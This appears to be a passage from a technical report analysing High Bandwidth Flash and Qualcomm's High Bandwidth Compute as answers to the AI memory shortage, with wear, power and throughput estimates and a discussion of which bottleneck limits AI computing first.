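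Google is the most important supporter of HBF. Google DeepMind's Ma made the August case for larger memory on a panel about HBF with SK hynix and Sandisk. According to 박, Ma presented HBF as a new level of memory that could meet this need and predicted that the market for inference chips would grow more than tenfold in ten years. Google is a potential buyer, but Ma had already argued for HBF in the paper with Patterson, so the panel adds little independent evidence. Ma also did not announce an order or a plan for a TPU with HBF in the reported remarks.

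NAND Research's *High Bandwidth Flash* points out that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom have not joined the consortium. Samsung and Micron have not joined either. Without Nvidia or AMD, HBF would reach only a small part of the accelerator market. But interest extends beyond the four members. In December, Lee Seung-pil of SK hynix said that about 25 companies, including Meta, were commenting on the specification (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 1월 HBF 규격 공개…구글과 협력 확대"*).

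At the AI Infra Summit, HBF seems to have been a secondary subject even for SK hynix. Euicheol Lim's talk on 16 September had HBF in its title, but *SK하이닉스, '연산하는 메모리'로 AI 병목 푼다…"S램보다 용량 300배"* (권, 2026) is mostly about memory that does part of the calculation itself. Lim presented HBF as a coming technology that would fill the gap in speed and capacity between HBM and solid-state drives. He also said that GPUs with HBM alone were becoming less able to meet demands that now range from agents that must respond very quickly to services that need long contexts at low cost.

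### Delay, page size, wear and heat

Because flash reads whole pages, small scattered reads waste most of its bandwidth. The specification lets an accelerator request as little as 64 bytes, but the flash still has to sense the full 4,096-byte page. If the accelerator uses only those 64 bytes, a stack rated at 1.6 terabytes a second delivers about 26 gigabytes a second of useful data. HBM reads 32 bytes at a time, according to Ma and Patterson, so it wastes far less.

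Writing to high-bandwidth flash is much slower than reading from it. The base die has to collect a full page before writing, and the flash must erase a whole block of pages before reusing any of them. Son and colleagues assume that writing a page takes 100 microseconds. At that speed, eight stacks could write 0.128 terabytes a second, 1% of their read speed.

Each cycle of writing and erasing also wears out the cells. *Enabling High-Bandwidth Flash for Generative Recommendation Serving with Write-Aware KV Cache Policy* (2026) estimates the lifetime of HBF as

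$$\text{lifetime} = \frac{\text{capacity} \times \text{write cycles}}{\text{bytes written per second}}$$

Flash that stores one bit per cell lasts about 100,000 write cycles. A 512-gigabyte stack can therefore be written with about 51 million gigabytes before it wears out, or an average of 541 megabytes a second for three years. Llama 3.3 70B adds about 0.33 megabytes to its KV cache for each token, so at that rate one stack could store about 1,650 new tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers, and eight stacks could store about 13,200.

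The Rubin accelerator in the earlier example could in theory generate 125,000 tokens a second. At that rate, even eight stacks would wear out in less than four months. Real services run more slowly and newer models store less per token, but Son and colleagues also found that most of the workloads they simulated would need far more than 100,000 cycles in three years. *Lachesis* (2026) points out that a worn-out stack is expensive because it shares a package with the GPU and cannot be replaced separately.

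Heat is harder to assess because the power estimates differ. Ma and Patterson expect an HBF stack to use less than 80 watts, compared with 40 for HBM4. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (An, Li and Du, 2026) assumes 8 trillionths of a joule per bit read, or about 100 watts for a Grade 2 stack at full speed. *HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports that SK hynix's own simulation assumes about 160 watts. Eight stacks could therefore add about 600 to 1,300 watts to a package that is already hard to cool.

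### Which data belong in flash

A model's weights suit HBF best because they don't change during inference and the accelerator can read them in large pieces. Replacing all the weights every day for three years would use only about 1% of the flash's write cycles. Ma and Patterson also suggest storing large collections that change slowly, such as web pages for a search service or a code library for a programming assistant. The processed form of a long document that many users ask about would also work, since it is written once and read many times.

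The KV cache of an ordinary conversation is the disputed case. Ma and Patterson rule out storing it in HBF because every token adds to the cache. *Lachesis* argues that HBF has to hold KV caches for operators to benefit fully from its capacity, because caches grow with the number of users while the weights do not. The model also writes each entry once and reads it again for every later token. Ahn similarly argued in October that inference involves far more reading than writing.

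Li and colleagues, however, found that writes to HBF outnumbered reads when they simulated it as overflow storage, the role that solid-state drives have today. This was true for all four of the recordings they used, each covering two hours of real requests to Alibaba's Qwen models. The system kept caches in faster memory if it was about to reuse them and sent the rest to HBF, where they were often never used again.

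The two findings are compatible, because the system reads a conversation's cache constantly while the conversation is in progress but may never read it again afterward. Flash wear depends on the total amount written, so a high ratio of reads to writes does not prevent it. Operators could put selected caches in HBF, such as those they expect to reuse many times, but putting all caches there would require much more durable flash.

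### The time to read the whole memory once

Dividing a memory's capacity by its bandwidth gives the time an accelerator needs to read the whole memory once. If this time is long, the memory can store much more data than the accelerator can use for each token.

OXMIQ Labs, which designs GPU technology for other companies to license, presented a comparison of HBM and HBF at the Hot Chips conference in August. The company modelled racks of 72 GPUs, matching the HBM and HBF versions for cost and power. The capacities and bandwidths are from Tom's Hardware, and the last column is calculated from them.

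| Memory in the rack | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 20.7 TB | 1,584 TB/s | 13 ms |
| HBF only | 294.9 TB | 922 TB/s | 320 ms |
| Both | 89.3 TB | 279–1,418 TB/s | 63–320 ms |

OXMIQ seems to have used the earlier figure of 22 terabytes a second for Nvidia's Rubin. At the 19.2 terabytes a second that Nvidia now lists, the HBM rack would need 15 milliseconds.

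A dense model reads all its weights for every token. One that filled the HBM rack could give a single user at most 76 tokens a second. A model that filled the HBF rack would be 14 times as large, and the limit would be about three tokens a second. HBF also slows down any dense model that already fits in HBM. A 10-terabyte model, for example, would fit in either rack, but each token would take 11 milliseconds with HBF and 6 with HBM.

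Suppose a service promises 20 tokens a second, which allows 50 milliseconds per token. Bandwidth limits the HBF rack, which can read only 16% of its contents in that time. The other 84% is useful only for data that the model does not need for every token. The HBM rack could read all of its contents nearly four times in the same 50 milliseconds, so it runs out of capacity first.

Mixture-of-experts models have a lot of such data. *"에이전트 AI 시대, 메모리가 성능 가른다"…SK하이닉스 '3D 적층' 해법 제시* (최, 2026) reports an SK hynix example in which a model with 3.5 terabytes of weights must read 4.4 terabytes a second to produce 20 tokens a second. That is 0.22 terabytes per token, or about 6% of the weights. Eight Grade 2 stacks could hold the whole model next to one accelerator and supply data fast enough for up to 56 tokens a second. Storing the weights alone in HBM would take 13 accelerators with 288 gigabytes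 each.

The advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because their tokens need different experts. If each token uses a fraction q of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of N tokens uses on average

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

of them. With q at 6%, a batch of 32 users needs about 87% of the weights at every step. Reading them from the eight HBF stacks takes about 250 milliseconds, which leaves each user with four tokens a second. In total, the accelerator produces about 130 tokens a second. Thirteen Rubins could produce about 200 each with the same batch, before counting KV caches and network delays. HBF lets an operator with few users avoid buying 12 accelerators, but an operator with enough users to keep all 13 busy gets more from each one with HBM.

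OXMIQ's results for Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, show the same change. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs could hold its own copy of the model with HBF, whereas OXMIQ needed eight GPUs per copy with HBM, which limited the rack to nine copies. But as the number of tokens per second rose, tokens eventually became cheaper to produce with HBM, according to TrendForce's *HBF Promises Massive Capacity but Could Reportedly Cost More Than HBM* (2026).

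The eight-GPU figure probably includes a generous allowance for caches, because a trillion weights at half a byte each take 500 gigabytes, which would fit in the HBM of two GPUs. A smaller allowance would reduce HBF's advantage at low throughput. OXMIQ sells neither kind of memory, so it has less reason than a memory maker to favour one. However, its comparison models hardware that does not exist.

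### Simulations by SK hynix and Sandisk

Supporters of HBF most often cite a simulation by SK hynix, published as *H3* (Ha, Kim and Kim, IEEE Computer Architecture Letters, 2026). According to NAND Research, the company simulated a GPU of the same class as Nvidia's B200 with eight stacks of HBM3E and eight of HBF. This system achieved up to 2.69 times the throughput per watt of one with only HBM.

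The design stores only read-only data in the flash: the weights and the stored form of context that many requests share. This avoids wear and most slow writes, but it means the result doesn't apply to ordinary chat, where each user has a separate history. The simulation also adds eight HBF stacks without removing any HBM, so a company with a fixed budget would have to compare the extra stacks with buying more GPUs. The assumed 160 watts per stack is pessimistic, though, and HBF would do better if Ma and Patterson's estimate of less than 80 watts is right. NAND Research says nobody has published an independent check of the 2.69 figure.

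In a Sandisk simulation of reading the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, a system with HBF came within 2.2% of a hypothetical system with unlimited HBM capacity, according to BriefGlance's *SK hynix, Sandisk Target AI Memory Wall with New HBF Standard* (2026). BriefGlance gives no details of the set-up and is a weak source for a technical result. If the simulation assumed the same bandwidth for both memories, one would expect a small difference, since reading weights in order is the easiest task for flash. The result would then show that good scheduling can hide the long read delay, but not that a real stack can reach the assumed bandwidth.

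Both results are simulations by companies that plan to sell HBF.

### Simulations by university researchers

Son and colleagues, from ETH Zürich and the South Korean university POSTECH, replaced most or all of the HBM in a simulated GPU with HBF. They used two Llama models and required each token to arrive within 0.1 seconds. With eight GPUs, the HBF versions could serve 1.3 to 5.3 times as many users at once as the HBM4 version. Holding either model took at least four GPUs with HBM4 but only one with HBF.

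These results assume 1.6 terabytes a second per stack. When Son and colleagues lowered the bandwidth to 0.35 terabytes a second, which they consider realistic for existing flash, the system could often serve fewer users than with HBM4. In one case, up to 95% of the HBF capacity went unused because the GPU could not read it quickly enough. HBF was most useful for long contexts and for work without a deadline. *FlashAccel* (2026) also reports 2.49 times the throughput per GPU in simulation after adding six HBF stacks.

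An and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, asked whether the savings would pay for the flash. They kept KV caches for active conversations in ordinary memory and used HBF mainly for weights. Across nine models, HBF reduced the number of GPUs needed in 98 of 468 comparisons. Most of the savings came from short chats and from conversations that users resumed after a minute. HBF never reduced the number needed for agents that use tools.

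The highest price at which HBF saves money, measured in GPUs per stack, is

$$p^* = \frac{N_B - N_d}{S_d}$$

where N_B is the number of GPUs needed without HBF, N_d the number needed with it and S_d the number of HBF stacks. Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta with 816 billion weights, needed 16 Nvidia H200s without HBF, or two H200s and eight stacks with it. The stacks would therefore save money at any price below 1.75 GPUs each, including the cost of installing them. At half the price of a GPU per stack, 63 of the 98 savings remained.

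HBF was much less useful in large installations. With 100 GPUs serving chat, there were 25 cases where both systems met the speed target, and HBF lowered throughput in nine of them and raised it in none. HBF did help three very large models at that scale, but only for offline work on GPUs with as little memory as a gaming card. The results also depended heavily on the assumptions. When An and colleagues varied nine settings in a sample of 14 savings, only two of the savings remained under every change. But their main simulation used a conservative speed, because it limited each stack to 20 watts and therefore to 281 gigabytes a second.

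Li and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, got the worst results. When HBF replaced solid-state drives as storage for KV caches, requests took 2 to 5.5 times as long on average. The slowdown came mainly from HBF taking the place of HBM in the package, which in one design based on the B200 halved each GPU's HBM capacity and bandwidth. Changing the flash's read and write delays by a factor of 3.75 altered the total time by less than 1%. Li and colleagues did not test HBF for storing weights, and they expect it to be useful with a more selective design.

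Together, the university studies support HBF for large models with few simultaneous users, provided it does not displace much HBM. They support it much less for busy services, which can spread a model over many GPUs anyway.

### When HBF might arrive

Reports give dates from 2026 to 2030, partly because they refer to different stages.

| Date | Stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | first samples | BriefGlance |
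| End of 2026 | pilot production line | NAND Research |
| 2027 | samples of Sandisk's first HBF product for inference | TrendForce |
| 2027 | start of commercial production | NAND Research |
| 2028 | GPUs with HBF and graphics memory | Li and colleagues |
| 2030 | GPUs with HBF and HBM in one package | Li and colleagues |
| 2030 | SK hynix's target for commercial use | 권 |

The first date is from February and seems to have slipped. In August, Sandisk said it had finished designing its first HBF die and would have samples in 2027 (ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026)). The dates from Li and colleagues are projections from a roadmap by KAIST, a South Korean university, not company plans.

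Even if HBF samples arrive in 2027, widespread use could take until around 2030. Chip companies can't add HBF to a finished GPU, so they have to design the package for it from the start, which takes years. Developers also need to change the software that runs models so that it controls which data to keep in flash and when to fetch it. Companies may hesitate to do this work until they have tested real stacks.

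Lee said in December that customers were reluctant to change their GPUs for HBF. SK hynix is therefore considering other ways to attach it, such as a separate fast link or a plug-in card. This could bring HBF to market sooner but might lose much of the bandwidth. When An and colleagues limited the link to 64 gigabytes a second, only three of their 14 sample savings remained.

HBF may be easier to adopt in machines without HBM, where it could increase both speed and capacity. Lee compared a planned workstation with two HBF stacks to Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small AI computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second. If SK hynix meets its targets, the workstation would have 640 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. It could read its whole memory in 200 milliseconds, compared with 469 for the DGX Spark.

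### Whether flash would ease the shortage

Ma and Patterson argue that HBF would ease the global memory shortage by making AI systems less dependent on HBM. In the Muse example, the HBF version uses two H200s instead of sixteen, so it needs 282 gigabytes of HBM rather than 2,256, a reduction of 1,974. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, so the freed wafer area could produce nearly six terabytes of DDR5. The system also needs four terabytes of flash, but flash comes from different production lines.

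The saving comes from using fewer GPUs. Each GPU in SK hynix's simulation kept all its HBM, so an operator that added HBF this way without buying fewer GPUs would not free any DRAM. An operator might also use the extra capacity to run larger models.

Flash has been in short supply too, but TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027. If it arrives, flash makers will have spare manufacturing capacity and a good reason to look for a new product. HBF could still use a lot of that capacity. Most solid-state drives store three or four bits per cell, so if HBF stores only one to resist wear, a stack will need at least three times as many cells as an ordinary drive that holds the same amount of data.

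HBF will almost certainly come too late to help in 2027, when Tan expects the shortage to be worse. It could reduce demand for HBM towards the end of the decade, mainly among operators who now buy GPUs just to have enough memory.

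## Qualcomm's HBC as an answer to the lack of speed

Qualcomm (2026) introduced High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) in June, a design intended mainly to increase speed. Qualcomm's AI200 accelerator uses LPDDR5X memory, and a rack of these cards holds 43 terabytes of it. A rack of the AI250, the first product with HBC, will hold the same amount of memory but should read it 18 times as fast.

There is little doubt that HBC is the technology behind Tony Pialis's summit talk on 16 September. Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data-centre business, does not name HBC in the remark about tokens per watt that Albertson quotes, but he used the same measure to introduce it to investors in June, in slides published by Qualcomm (2026).

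### A processor underneath the memory

In most AI accelerators, HBM sits beside the processor on an interposer, a layer of silicon with tens of thousands of fine wires. Each weight has to travel from the DRAM sideways through the interposer to the processor. Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026) calls this kind of packaging one of the most expensive and scarce resources in the supply chain.

HBC places a compute chip directly beneath a stack of LPDDR chips. Manufacturers bond whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, and vertical wires carry the data down through the silicon. Leong (2026) reports in *Qualcomm Validates HBC Silicon With Huge 18x Leap In AI Memory Bandwidth* that this design shortens the data's path from millimetres to micrometres. The wires can also spread across the area of the chip rather than only along an edge, which leaves room for many more. According to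 Jon Peddie Research, the finished stack sits on a standard organic substrate, the cheaper base used for ordinary chips.

The short wires help most when the calculation happens inside the stack. Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) describes how the compute chip handles memory-bound operations and a main processor does the rest.

Attention in Llama 3.3 70B, for example, reads a 33-gigabyte KV cache for every new token when the context is 100,000 tokens long. If the compute chips do this work, the main processor sends them about 1.3 megabytes of queries and receives about as much in results. More than 12,000 bytes then move inside the stacks for every byte that moves between the stacks and the main processor.

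The newest HBM also has a logic chip at the bottom of each stack, which customers can adapt. Qualcomm argues that HBC is still different because data in HBM must leave the stack before a processor can use it. But HBM makers could make their logic chips do arithmetic too, and SK hynix spoke at the summit about memory that does part of the calculation. Samsung's planned zHBM would also place memory on top of the accelerator, so other companies may soon use the same idea as Qualcomm.

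### The energy needed to move a bit

To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire. Each change of voltage uses about

$$E = \frac{1}{2} C V^2$$

where V is the change in voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. Capacitance grows with length. At roughly 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, a five-millimetre wire uses about 0.5 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, for a change of one volt. A vertical wire of 50 micrometres uses about a hundredth as much, plus a little for the contacts at each end.

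In 2020, Intel published figures for several ways of connecting chips. At 10 terabytes (80 trillion bits) a second, each picojoule used per bit adds 80 watts of power.

| Connection | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Power at 10 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side on an ordinary package | 1.7 | 136 W |
| Side by side, joined by fine silicon wiring | 0.5 | 40 W |
| Stacked, joined by solder bumps | 0.15 | 12 W |
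| Stacked, joined by direct copper bonds | less than 0.05 | less than 4 W |

Moving from fine silicon wiring to direct copper bonds therefore saves about 36 watts. But the connection uses only a small part of the memory's energy. Ma and Patterson put an HBM4 stack at 40 watts. It delivers about 2 terabytes a second, so it uses 2.4 picojoules per bit. At that energy per bit, 10 terabytes a second would take about 195 watts, so a better connection alone would save only 18%.

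The memory would have to use only 39 watts to deliver five times the bandwidth per watt. The other 120 watts of savings must come from elsewhere. Some could come from inside the DRAM chips, where data no longer has to cross several millimetres of silicon to reach a central strip of vertical wires. But shorter wires do not reduce the energy needed to read the memory cells. Ma and Patterson expect processing near memory to deliver two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, so Qualcomm's claim of six times is optimistic.

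### Qualcomm's claims and their baselines

Qualcomm compares HBC with a different baseline in each of its main claims.

| Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 18 times the effective bandwidth | its own AI200, per card |
| 6 times the bandwidth per watt | published specifications of HBM products, per card |
| 200 times the capacity per watt | published specifications of SRAM products, per rack |
| 4 to 8 times the performance per watt | current GPU-based systems, per card |

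All four are Qualcomm's own estimates. Qualcomm's product page, *AI250*, lists the last one under "Superior Tokens per Watt", but according to a footnote it compares memory bandwidth per watt. The two measures give the same ratio only if memory bandwidth alone limits how many tokens each system produces.

The 200-fold advantage Qualcomm claims over SRAM is in capacity per watt, not total capacity. An AI250 rack would have about 307 gigabytes per kilowatt, so the claim implies about 1.5 gigabytes per kilowatt for SRAM systems. That is plausible, but customers buy SRAM systems for their speed. Qualcomm makes its comparison more credible by conceding in the second part that SRAM usually costs less for a given output when a model applies its weights for only a few users, and matches or beats HBC on energy per token. HBC does better on attention, because the growing KV cache soon exceeds the capacity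 of SRAM.

The sixfold claim is consistent with published ratings. TrendForce's *Qualcomm Reportedly Enlists Samsung, SK hynix as HBC Memory Partners* (2026) states that Qualcomm had not disclosed HBC's actual bandwidth, but the June announcement gives 133 terabytes a second per card. A rack has 56 cards and a power rating of 140 kilowatts, or 2,500 watts per card, which works out to 53 gigabytes a second per watt. Nvidia's B200, rated at about 1,000 watts, delivers 8 gigabytes a second per watt, so the AI250 would deliver nearly seven times as much.

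However, this compares whole accelerators, not just their memory. A processor with fewer arithmetic units uses less power and so scores better, even with the same memory. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) similarly objects to Qualcomm's comparison of HBC with HBM, because HBC is an accelerator with memory on top, while HBM is only memory. SemiAccurate still finds the 18-fold gain over the AI200 plausible.

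Qualcomm's figures don't include the number of stacks on a card, the bandwidth and capacity of each stack, or the speed of the compute chips. These details matter because 133 terabytes a second is the sum of the bandwidth inside all the stacks. If one user's KV cache sits in a tenth of the stacks, the compute chips can read it at only a tenth of that speed. Software has to spread the data evenly across the stacks to reach the full speed.

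### How much faster a model could answer

An AI250 card could read all 768 gigabytes of its memory in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 15 for a Rubin and about 330 for a Grade 2 HBF stack to read theirs. It would read the weights of the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples in about 0.53 milliseconds, which would allow a single user up to 1,900 tokens a second, compared with 274 on a Rubin.

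At the speeds HBC would allow, communication between memory stacks would become a large part of the remaining delay. The model's weights would be spread over many stacks, which would have to combine their results at least twice in each of its 80 layers. If each of these 160 exchanges took one microsecond, they would add 0.16 milliseconds per token and reduce the ceiling to about 1,460 tokens a second. Doubling the memory bandwidth again would then raise the ceiling by only about 60%, because the exchanges would take just as long.

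Batching would reduce the advantage, because serving more users at once requires more arithmetic for each byte read. Newer forms of attention would reduce it for the same reason. DeepSeek's latent attention, for example, does about 100 to 200 operations per byte. To keep up with 133 terabytes a second, the AI250's compute chips would need to perform between 13,300 and 26,600 trillion operations a second. A Rubin's peak is 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. HBC's advantage in attention, which Qualcomm presents as its best case, holds mainly for conventional attention, which needs very little calculation per byte.

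### The first test chips

On 2 November, Qualcomm announced that its first HBC chips had passed tests in its San Diego laboratory. Nexithon Technologies' *Qualcomm's HBC Silicon Passes the Lab. Volume Is the Real Test* (2026) is the most detailed account, though a secondary source. Engineers used random weights and inputs to test reading, writing and calculation beside the memory, but did not run a complete language model.

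From these tests, Qualcomm estimated 18 times the effective bandwidth of LPDDR5X and more than five times the bandwidth per watt of HBM4. (Leong gives the first baseline as DDR5, but it is LPDDR5X in Qualcomm's documents.) Nexithon Technologies treats the fivefold figure as a small reduction from June's sixfold target. The lower figure may also reflect a change of baseline, because Qualcomm now uses projected HBM4 specifications for the comparison. Gerardo Giaretta of Qualcomm put the advantage at five to six times, depending on the method of comparison.

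These results make it much more likely that the stack can work, but they provide little evidence of a finished product's speed. The test chips had two layers of DRAM, while the AI250 will have four. Qualcomm also adjusted the measurements to the conditions it expects in the final product, and did not report tokens per second. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) noted in August that nobody had benchmarked HBC independently, and these results come from Qualcomm's own laboratory.

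### Schedule and partners

In June, Qualcomm expected to send customers AI250 samples in mid-2027. *Qualcomm validates HBC memory architecture, targets AI250 samples in 1H27* (Liang, 2026) now puts the samples in the first half of 2027. Nexithon Technologies reports that Qualcomm has finished the design and sent it for manufacture.

The AI300, a successor with second-generation HBC, should reach customers as samples in 2028. Qualcomm promises 54 times the AI200's effective bandwidth, or about 400 terabytes a second per card. Shilov's (2026) headline, *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators*, uses the name AI350, but Qualcomm's product page, *AI300*, has the correct name.

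According to a report by the Korean outlet The Elec, relayed by TrendForce, Qualcomm designs HBC's compute chip and vertical wiring, Samsung and SK hynix stack the DRAM, and TSMC is expected to help with integration and packaging. The report draws on remarks by Durga Malladi, a Qualcomm executive, at an investor conference in August. Malladi had expected the two memory makers to resist HBC, but said both wanted to work more closely with Qualcomm.

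The memory makers have little reason to refuse, since they can sell DRAM for HBC while continuing to develop HBM. But their interest does not commit them to supplying large volumes. Six days before TrendForce's article, Counterpoint Research still considered it an open question who Qualcomm's main memory and packaging partners would be.

### Heat

A processor is harder to cool when it sits under DRAM, because its heat usually has to escape through the memory. Hot DRAM loses its charge faster, so it needs refreshing more often. Above about 85°C, manufacturers typically double the refresh rate, which uses more energy and leaves less time for reading data.

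Independent simulations suggest the heat problem is serious but manageable. In December 2025, the Belgian research institute imec modelled a GPU with four HBM stacks on top, each with 12 layers of DRAM. Without special measures, the GPU reached about 140°C, twice the temperature of a conventional design with the memory at the side. A combination of changes brought it down to about 71°C. One was halving the GPU's clock speed, which made AI training 28% slower.

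HBC should be easier to cool than imec's design, because it has fewer layers of DRAM and a processor meant for work that needs little arithmetic. A rough estimate supports this. LPDDR chips commonly hold 2 to 4 gigabytes, so four layers would hold 8 to 16 gigabytes, and a 768-gigabyte card would need 48 to 96 stacks. Dividing 2,500 watts among them gives each stack at most 26 to 52 watts, about as much as an HBM4 stack uses without any processor.

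The estimate also suggests that each stack would deliver 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes a second, about as much as a stack of HBM4. If so, much of the AI250's speed would come from using many small stacks, each with its own compute chip. But a low power budget also limits how much arithmetic those chips can do, which brings back the difficulty with latent attention and large batches.

### Yield and repair

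HBM makers can test individual chips and stack only the good ones. With wafer-to-wafer bonding, a bad chip on one wafer ends up attached to whatever lies above and below it. If a share $y_L$ of the compute chips works, and a share $y_D$ of the chips on each of n DRAM wafers, the share of working stacks is

$$Y = y_L \times y_D^n$$

before counting faults in the bonding itself. If 90% of the chips on every wafer work, 73% of stacks with two DRAM layers would be good, but only 59% of stacks with four. The two-layer test therefore leaves the harder manufacturing problem unsolved.

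Repair can greatly change these figures. Nexithon Technologies reports that the design has spare memory cells and can redirect data away from faulty ones. If this raised the usable share on each wafer to 98%, about 90% of four-layer stacks would work. Qualcomm's managers said in November that early yields were on track, but gave no figure.

Wafer-to-wafer bonding also requires the chips on the two wafers to be the same size, so a change in the DRAM can force Qualcomm to redesign the processor.

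### Dependence on Qualcomm's chips

An accelerator company can buy HBM from three makers and place it beside its own processor. HBC comes with a Qualcomm compute chip, so a company that owns Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs cannot simply add it to them. To get HBC, customers have to buy Qualcomm's accelerators, order a custom chip, or wait for Qualcomm's C1000 server processor, which is due in 2028 with HBC as an option.

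Qualcomm (2026) announced on 8 September that it would work with Amazon on customised chips and optical connections. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AWS Deal* describes the custom chip as an inference accelerator built around HBC. If that is right, one of the largest buyers of memory is taking the design seriously, but Amazon would still depend on Qualcomm for it. Nexithon Technologies also names Microsoft as an adopter of the AI250 and AI300, but gives no volume or date.

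HBC also depends on software, which Counterpoint Research expects to determine much of its success. Programmers have to decide which work to do inside the stacks, and much existing AI software is written for Nvidia's chips. Qualcomm plans to buy Modular, a company whose software runs models on hardware from different makers.

### Whether HBC would ease the shortage

HBC avoids two scarce products, HBM and interposers, but it still needs DRAM wafers. Its likely suppliers are two of the three companies that already cannot meet demand. HBC also uses LPDDR, as phones do, so it could bring Qualcomm data-centre customers while reducing the memory available to the phone makers that buy its processors.

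HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area of DDR5 per gigabyte, so the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a rack of 72 Rubins use as much silicon as about 62 terabytes of DDR5. If the DRAM in HBC were as compact as DDR5, the 43 terabytes in an AI250 rack would use 31% less silicon than the Rubin rack's HBM. But HBC also needs space for vertical wires and spare cells. If its DRAM takes more than 1.44 times the area of DDR5 per gigabyte, the AI250 rack's memory uses more silicon than the Rubin rack's.

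HBC does better when buyers want speed. By Qualcomm's figures, an AI250 rack has 5.4 times the bandwidth of the Rubin rack, so an operator who now buys extra GPUs for their bandwidth could need much less DRAM for the same work. An operator who needs memory capacity for many long conversations would save little or nothing. Samples are due only in 2027, so HBC can hardly affect the shortage before 2028.

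HBF and HBC therefore address different problems, and neither offers quick relief from the shortage:

| | HBF | HBC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | roughly that of HBM at best; slower if it displaces HBM | 5.4 times the bandwidth of a Rubin rack, by Qualcomm's figures |
| Capacity | up to 512 GB per stack, about ten times HBM4 | 768 GB per card, the same as the AI200 |
| Supply | could replace some HBM with flash towards 2030 | avoids HBM and interposers, but still uses scarce DRAM |

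## Whether memory comes first, and what memory-centric design means

HBF and HBC would matter most if memory limits AI computing more than anything else does. Testing the claim attributed to Patterson, that memory is the first bottleneck, requires an exact definition of "first bottleneck". A useful definition is the constraint whose loosening would add the most output, measured here in tokens.

### How to rank constraints

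Suppose an operator gets 1% more of one input, such as memory bandwidth or electricity, while everything else stays the same. The sensitivity of output to that input is

$$e_i = \frac{\text{percentage increase in output}}{\text{percentage increase in input } i}$$

A value of 0 means that more of the input adds nothing, and a value of 1 means that output grows in step with it. The first bottleneck is the input with the highest value. (A buyer might prefer to compare what one extra dollar adds, which can change the order, because 1% more bandwidth and 1% more electricity cost very different amounts.)

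Several constraints can limit production at once because some inputs are useless without each other. If the industry has exactly enough HBM and packaging capacity for ten million accelerators, increasing only one adds no accelerators, and building a million more requires 10% more of both.

Constraints also limit speed together when their delays add up. When the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples is split over eight Rubins, each chip needs 0.46 milliseconds to read its share of the weights for one token, and the chips have to exchange results 160 times per token. The table leaves out calculation and KV caches.

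| Time per exchange | Tokens/s for one user | Gain from doubling memory bandwidth | Gain from halving network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 1,624 | 59% | 15% |
| 5 microseconds | 796 | 22% | 47% |

With the same chips and model, the main bottleneck shifts from memory to the network when each exchange takes longer than about 2.9 microseconds.

In a data centre, electricity may matter more than either. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts and each accelerator takes 2.5 kilowatts including its cooling, so the site can run 40,000. If a memory shortage limits the operator to 30,000 accelerators, more power won't help. With 50,000 accelerators, the site would lack power for 10,000 of them, and a larger memory supply would not let it run any more.

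The order of bottlenecks can differ again for the industry as a whole. A company that lacks power at one site can sometimes build at another, but nearly all companies buy DRAM from the same three makers.

### What the 75% figure counts

The best-known evidence for putting memory first is Cherian's figure that HBM and advanced DRAM make up more than 75% of the cost of an AI server's parts. That cost excludes electricity and buildings, and presumably network equipment outside the server. SEMICON Taiwan's programme note also refers to AI servers without naming a specific machine.

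Memory does come first, by this figure, for a buyer with a fixed budget for server parts. A 10% fall in memory prices would make each server 7.5% cheaper, so the same money would buy about 8% more servers. A 10% fall in the price of everything else would buy less than 3% more.

Much of memory's share of server cost reflects scarcity, however. TrendForce expects contract prices for server DRAM to rise by around 270% in 2026. If all the memory in a server had risen in price that much, it would have made up only about 45% of the cost at the old prices. HBM prices seem to have risen less so far, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, and memory was evidently a large expense even before the shortage.

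The figure may also be unusually high for Google because it designs its own accelerators. Google presumably pays much less for the processor in a TPU than other companies pay for an Nvidia GPU, whose price includes Nvidia's profit, so memory makes up a larger share of Google's cost.

Scarcity prices are still evidence that supply limits output, because companies that pay several times the old price for an extra gigabyte must expect to earn enough from it to justify it. The average DRAM price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. That is better evidence than the 75%, though it shows only that memory is scarce, not that it is too slow. XenoSpectrum reports that Google also used the fair in Taiwan to ask memory makers to produce more. Power is harder to judge by price, because a company waiting for a grid connection often can't get one sooner by paying more.

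### Power, cooling and tokens per watt

Tan named memory first at the summit, but he also named power and cooling. According to IT之家, he said designers could save power through the layout of chips and the connections between them. He also listed liquid cooling and microfluidic cooling, which sends liquid through tiny channels, and said he was investing in several of these directions. He had also put memory first in February, when Converge Digest reported that he considered it the most immediate bottleneck to building larger AI systems, with cooling, optical links, packaging and cluster software as other constraints.

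Google seems to rank its constraints differently depending on the size of the system. The headline of *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) names power as the bottleneck, and the article covers the same Taiwanese fair where Cherian called AI infrastructure "strictly memory-constrained". The two statements are compatible because Cherian was discussing the cost and design of servers, while Lin describes Google's plans to link TPUs across several data centres, where supplying electricity becomes harder.

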